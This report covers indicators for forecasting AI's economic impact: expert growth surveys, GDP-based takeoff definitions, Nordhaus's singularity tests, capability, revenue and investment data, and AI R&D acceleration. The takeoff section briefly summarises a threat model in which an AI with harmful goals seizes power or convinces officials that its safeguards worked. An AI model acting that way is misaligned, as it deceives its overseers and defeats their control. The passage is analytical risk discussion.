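| | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
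| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5% for 2025–29 is slightly optimistic compared with others. Eight of nine forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions were between 1.9% and 2.1%. To explain why growth would not be faster, economists most often cited the delays that followed electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

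The forecasts for rapid progress are harder to explain. Expecting growth of only 3.3% in 2025–29 is reasonable, because AI would reach the described abilities only near the end of that period. But by 2045–49, firms would have had at least 15 years to use machines that outperform people at most tasks, and the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5%, less than the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. This is partly because economists expect labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% of adults by 2050, which alone would lower growth by about half a percentage point a year. Strong bottlenecks, long delays or political resistance would have to explain the rest. Jones and Tonetti's argument could justify the forecast, because the machines would not outperform people at every task, but Trammell and Korinek's suggests that growth could be many times higher.

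The economists were also uncertain. For 2045–49 with rapid AI progress, they typically gave a growth range of 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they have different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The sample is a weakness. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, and only two of the economists came from the group selected for being well known. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and continent changed little, but people willing to spend a day on such a survey may still have unusual views about AI.

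### Whether people who underestimated AI were wrong about growth

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI released an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

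Yet most forecasters, including Todd, had also said that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd considers them right. A correct growth forecast does not show whether a forecaster expected AI to remain weak or expected strong AI to take a long time to affect growth. Those who expected weak AI should have been surprised that it became strong and growth still barely changed, and those who expected the delay have better grounds for confidence.

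Karger and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much underestimating AI capabilities affects growth forecasts. Economists expect 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% with rapid progress, to which they give a 14% chance, so their average for the other two scenarios must be about 2.4%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% lifts the overall forecast only to about 2.8% (0.5 × 3.3 + 0.5 × 2.4). Medians do not combine this neatly, but the correction is clearly small. Economists who badly underestimated AI would therefore need to change their growth forecasts only slightly, unless they were also wrong about bottlenecks and delays.

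There is some evidence that forecasters also underestimated the speed of adoption. Most expected workers to use AI for 4% of tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. These results are a reason to expect somewhat shorter delays. But $100 billion is only about a third of a percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad, so AI revenue could easily grow much faster than expected without visibly changing national growth.

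The company leaders' better record does not make their growth forecasts reliable, because they were predicting the progress of systems they were building and could test every week. To predict growth of 10 or 15% a year, Amodei also has to be right about how quickly hospitals, builders and governments will change, and Todd's comparison does not show that Amodei can predict this better than anyone else.

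## Which indicators suit which forecasting questions

Some forecasters use economic growth to judge how much warning people will get before AI becomes dangerously powerful. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring the speed of an AI "takeoff", the transition to extremely powerful AI, by how quickly world output doubles. Many people adopted his definition, but critics think decisive events could happen before growth changes.

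### The dispute over GDP and AI takeoff

Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will transform the world before the strongest ones exist. He expects AI that makes the economy grow by 100% a year to come after AI that makes it grow by 50%, probably by years rather than months. He also considers world output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage.

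Growth may give little warning even if he is right. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, describes an economy in which AI can do everything people do and AI output triples every year. The figures below assume that human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
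| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Even so, growth is still only 7% three years before output doubles in a single year. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the takeoff would be fast.

*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe should care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. More capable AI would cause both that loss and faster economic growth. But the two may require different capabilities and may lag behind them by different amounts of time, so there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time.

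He gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace huge numbers of workers, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to steer a political movement. Power can also change hands quickly. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, while companies need years just to build factories and win customers from established rivals. Governments might also keep their best AI secret instead of selling access to it. Instead of seizing power, an AI with harmful goals might only need to help convince officials that its safeguards had worked, which many respected people would already be saying.

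Kokotajlo also points out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. A commenter on the essay's forum version objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, while common estimates are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his case less than he had thought.

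Christiano's best reply, as Kokotajlo describes it in a later review of the essay, is that he expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products. Each generation of AI could then raise growth before a substantially better one arrives. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

Events since 2020 support Kokotajlo's view that economic growth can lag behind AI capabilities. AI has progressed from writing passable paragraphs to solving famous mathematical problems, with at most a small effect on growth so far. This does not show that AI could take control of anything before growth rises, because that would require other abilities. But a forecaster who waits for faster growth before worrying about dangerous capabilities could easily wait too long.

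Christiano's definition is still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Anyone who expects both a slow takeoff and a doubling of world output during 2030 must also expect growth to average at least 19% a year over some earlier four-year period, such as 2026–29. Growth is now about 3% a year, so at least one of the first two expectations is probably wrong.

Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by whether small AI failures give warning of large ones, whether the leading systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects are near the front, and how strange the world has become. He admits that these are harder to measure than GDP.

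### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) proposed six tests of whether improvements in computing are about to make economic growth rise very rapidly. The tests are based on signs that should appear in economic data as growth starts to accelerate. He considers the singularity to have arrived when growth reaches 20% a year.

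His model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software). Labour barely grows, while information capital improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is below one, labour becomes a bottleneck and growth slows. If it is above one, firms keep shifting towards computers, which earn a growing share of income, and growth keeps accelerating because the economy can use its extra output to make more computers.

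In one simulation, capital becomes 10% more productive every year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

| Test | Why it would suggest a singularity | Nordhaus's result |
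|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | A shortage of workers would no longer limit output | Unclear, because estimates are close to one |
| Productivity growth is rising | Better computers would raise output faster every year | Failed: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines would be doing more of the work | Passed: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
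| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Machines would be helping to make more machines | Failed: the ratio had been falling slowly |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Computers and software would be driving the growth | Passed, but the rise was slow |
| Statisticians are missing more and more productivity growth | The acceleration might have started unnoticed | Failed: TFP was not growing quickly in industries that use computers |

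When Nordhaus released the first version in 2015, he concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth reaches 20% a year when capital's share of income is about 80%. At the rate capital's share had been rising, it would reach that level in about 2100.

That date deserves little weight, because Nordhaus extrapolated in a straight line, although the process speeds up in his own model. His data also show how well earlier computers replaced workers. If a new kind of AI can replace workers much more easily, the elasticity will rise, and no one could have predicted that from the older figures. The tests are better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at predicting when one will start.

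### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 US indicators of "transformative AI", meaning economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's but in much less time. A team that includes Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell now applies this revised set of tests every month.

The team kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. They dropped the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured growth because nobody publishes reliable, regular estimates of either. They also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. It would rise if firms built many data centres before producing much more, but it would fall later if each machine became far more productive. They added other indicators, including interest rates and energy use.

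For each indicator, the researchers estimate its trend and normal fluctuations, typically from 1997 to 2019. They then simulate its values as if it had stayed at its 2010 level, and see where its latest one-year average falls among them. An average in the top 5% of simulated values counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. An average in the bottom 20% counts as evidence against transformation, and the rest are neutral.

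| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
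| Against | None |

The last two neutral indicators measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. A share of 100% for electronics would mean that machines made electronics and all their inputs without human labour. The share has been flat or falling slightly.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong in May. The difference seems to be real interest rates, which an earlier version of the tracker rated neutral.

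If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, about 2.4 of the 12 would be rated mild or strong by chance (12 × 0.2). Six are, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the indicators tend to move together, and an indicator that was already rising before 2019 scores well just by continuing to rise. Both strong ratings come from such long trends. The researchers chose this rule because they think a persistent trend is also evidence, but a strong rating does not show that AI changed anything.

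The size of the change would be more informative. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, or three to four percentage points a year. If capital's share started rising that fast, the rise would be hard to explain as a continuation of the old trend.

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Spending on computers and software has risen, while growth in output and productivity has not clearly changed. We would expect this pattern early in an investment boom, whether or not the investment eventually pays off.

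### Capability scores and performance on real work

Capability scores change long before any economic statistic does, because researchers can test a model as soon as a company releases it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress at that rate.

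The index is good for comparing the pace of progress across periods, but a one-point gain has no fixed economic value. A single jump can also be misleading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own scores higher than Epoch's independent ones. The model may also have been unusually large, in which case progress could slow once computing power returned to its trend.

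Tests on real work show how much of this progress is useful to an employer. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

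OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 scored about the same on the capabilities index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable. A forecaster relying on the index alone would have missed that difference. But Epoch is one small research group, and its tasks may be unusually hard to specify.

The gains from better scores may also arrive suddenly. If a model's report is 80% as good as it needs to be, someone still has to check and fix it, which may take nearly as long as writing a new one. A few more points could let the employer use the report as it is. The share of tasks on which a model meets the employer's standard is therefore more useful to a forecaster than the model's average score.

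### Revenue, computing capacity and adoption

AI companies' revenue shows what customers will pay for, and it changes months or years before productivity figures do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic made up a larger share of the total. Annual rates based on a few months are also unreliable, because one quarter of 68% growth is equivalent to an eightfold annual rate.

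Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. Todd notes that revenue can understate AI's value because competition from free models keeps prices down. Revenue can also overstate lasting demand if customers are only experimenting or are spending investors' money.

These growth rates are above the threefold threshold that separates slow from fast takeoffs in the simple model of AI and human output. But OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, $100 billion a year by July 2026, is about a thousandth of world output. It would have to triple every year for more than six years to match what people now produce, and growth rates usually fall long before that.

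Computing capacity limits how much work AI can do, so it is an early indicator of how much AI can be used. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. But chips can sit in warehouses waiting for electricity, and those in use may be producing videos rather than anything that raises productivity. Better software can also get more work out of the same chips.

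Adoption surveys show whether people are using that capacity. About 69% of firms in four rich countries used AI last winter, so this measure is becoming less useful because it cannot rise much further. The share of work tasks involving AI has far more room to grow, since it was 5.7% at the end of 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that use at work has generally risen, but some recent surveys show a decline. If use kept falling while models improved, it would suggest that people had tried AI at work and found it less useful than they expected.

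Payroll records avoid the problems of self-reports. For its June update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracked 25,000 American firms that had employed 4.6 million workers when ChatGPT was released. Since then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

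The fall in employment among young workers was clearer in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI than in those where they work alongside it, as we would expect if AI were replacing beginners. But the Danish chatbot study found the same age pattern whether or not firms encouraged AI use, and another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Youth employment is an early sign of possible job losses but weak evidence about output.

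### Investment

Investment shows what companies expect to earn from AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
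| As a share of American GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, so the current boom is already much larger. But the spending totals are worldwide and include some warehouses and offices.

Wachter and Wachter infer the companies' expectations from this spending. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to how productive it is, so companies that want far more data centres must expect each one to produce more. To justify the spending planned for 2027, productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold. That alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. If further increases of the same size follow, the total could reach 58 points, with AI making up 39% of the economy.

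The calculation assumes that companies invest only where they expect to break even. They may instead invest to avoid falling behind rivals, and they can all be wrong at once, as telecommunications companies were. Rising investment is therefore good evidence of what executives believe but weaker evidence that they are right.

Stanford's researchers track interest rates because people who expect to become much richer have less reason to save, which would push rates up. Wachter and Wachter expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate in their model rises by only half a percentage point, because the future is so uncertain that people still want safe assets. If their model is right, low interest rates would not rule out an AI boom.

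### The speed of AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could improve faster than past trends suggest, well before national output changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusual because outsiders saw a company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

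The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is a measurement error.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to Lorica, METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, less than a year away. That extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence, which mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence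 that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October report found no significant speed-up in the lab's own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

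The two labs may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. Both companies also have commercial reasons to describe their progress in a particular way. An acceleration across all developers on an independent index would be more convincing than either company's figures.

Researchers' code output is a poor substitute for such an index. A commenter on a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa of METR considers a researcher who spends half the time coding and half on other work, where every result needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the number of results and the useful code behind them. If a lab reports that its code output has much more than doubled, its researchers are probably using code in place of other work or writing code that matters less.

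Staff surveys are not much better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at judging such effects.

Companies use these measures to decide when to take precautions, so timing matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. GDP figures would not have helped Anthropic decide when to take precautions.

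### Updating on a weak productivity figure

Productivity figures measure AI's effect on output most directly, but they are among the last indicators to move. How much a weak figure should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new probability = (old probability × chance of the figure if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (the same product added up over all hypotheses)

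Suppose a forecaster considers three hypotheses about AI and American productivity: AI will have little effect before 2040, it will have a large effect that starts only after 2030, or a large effect has already begun. Suppose also that output per hour then grows by less than 1% over a full year.

Suppose true productivity growth is 1.5% a year if AI is having little effect now, and 3% if a boom has begun. Recent quarterly figures have a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, so a one-year average has a standard error of about 0.95 points (1.9 ÷ √4). The chance that the one-year average falls below 1% is then about 30% without a boom and 2% with one.

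| Hypothesis | Old probability | Chance of a figure below 1% | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little effect before 2040 | 40% | 30% | 0.120 | 49% |
| Large effect, starting after 2030 | 40% | 30% | 0.120 | 49% |
| Large effect already under way | 20% | 2% | 0.004 | 2% |

The weak figure almost rules out a boom that has already begun. But it lowers the chance that AI will have a large effect before 2040 only from 60% to 51%, because we would expect the same figure today whether the boom is delayed or never comes. The forecaster needs other evidence to tell those two apart, such as whether models are starting to meet employers' standards. If the forecaster had expected a delayed boom to be under way by 2035, the same weak figure that year would be strong evidence against it too.

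The 2% is probably too low, because the calculation ignores later revisions and a possible J-curve, in which hidden investment makes productivity look weak during a boom. If the chance of a weak figure during a boom were 10% instead, the probability that a boom was under way would fall from 20% to about 8%.

### Matching indicators to questions

None of these measures shows whether people are better off. Real GDP can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to well-being, as Trammell's examples show. Estimates of consumer surplus measure well-being better, but they leave out indirect effects, such as a new medicine or a lost job, and Stanford HAI warns that AI's benefits are spread unevenly. A forecaster should therefore look at the median user's benefit as well as the total, and at changes in pay and employment.

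The thresholds below are rough. They are large enough that ordinary noise would be an unlikely explanation.

| Question | Indicators to use | Latest reading | What should change a forecaster's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI becoming more capable? | Epoch's index, checked against real work | Record of 174, after rising about 14 points a year; no model met Epoch's standard on any of its tasks | Faster progress: 25 points in a year, or models meeting the standard on half the tasks. Slower: under 7 points in a year |
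| Is it being used? | Share of work tasks, AI revenue | 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025; $100 billion a year at two companies by July 2026 | More use: 15% of tasks. Less: a falling share of tasks for a year while models improve |
| Is it raising output? | Output per hour and TFP over at least two years, by industry | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year; TFP up 0.8% in 2025 | Yes: output per hour growing 3% a year for two years while hours also rise, with the largest gains where AI use is heaviest. No boom yet: under 1.5% a year for two years |
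| Are people better off? | Consumer surplus, including the median, alongside pay and employment | $172 billion a year; median value $11.40 a month | Yes: surplus rising by 1% of GDP in a year and a median above $50, without falling pay or employment. No: a falling median, or losses in pay that outweigh the surplus |
| Is AI speeding up AI research? | Outside assessments that cover several developers | 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic, 1.4 with all developers included; Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October | Yes: twice the earlier pace across developers for a year, without faster growth in computing power. No: a return to the earlier pace for a year |
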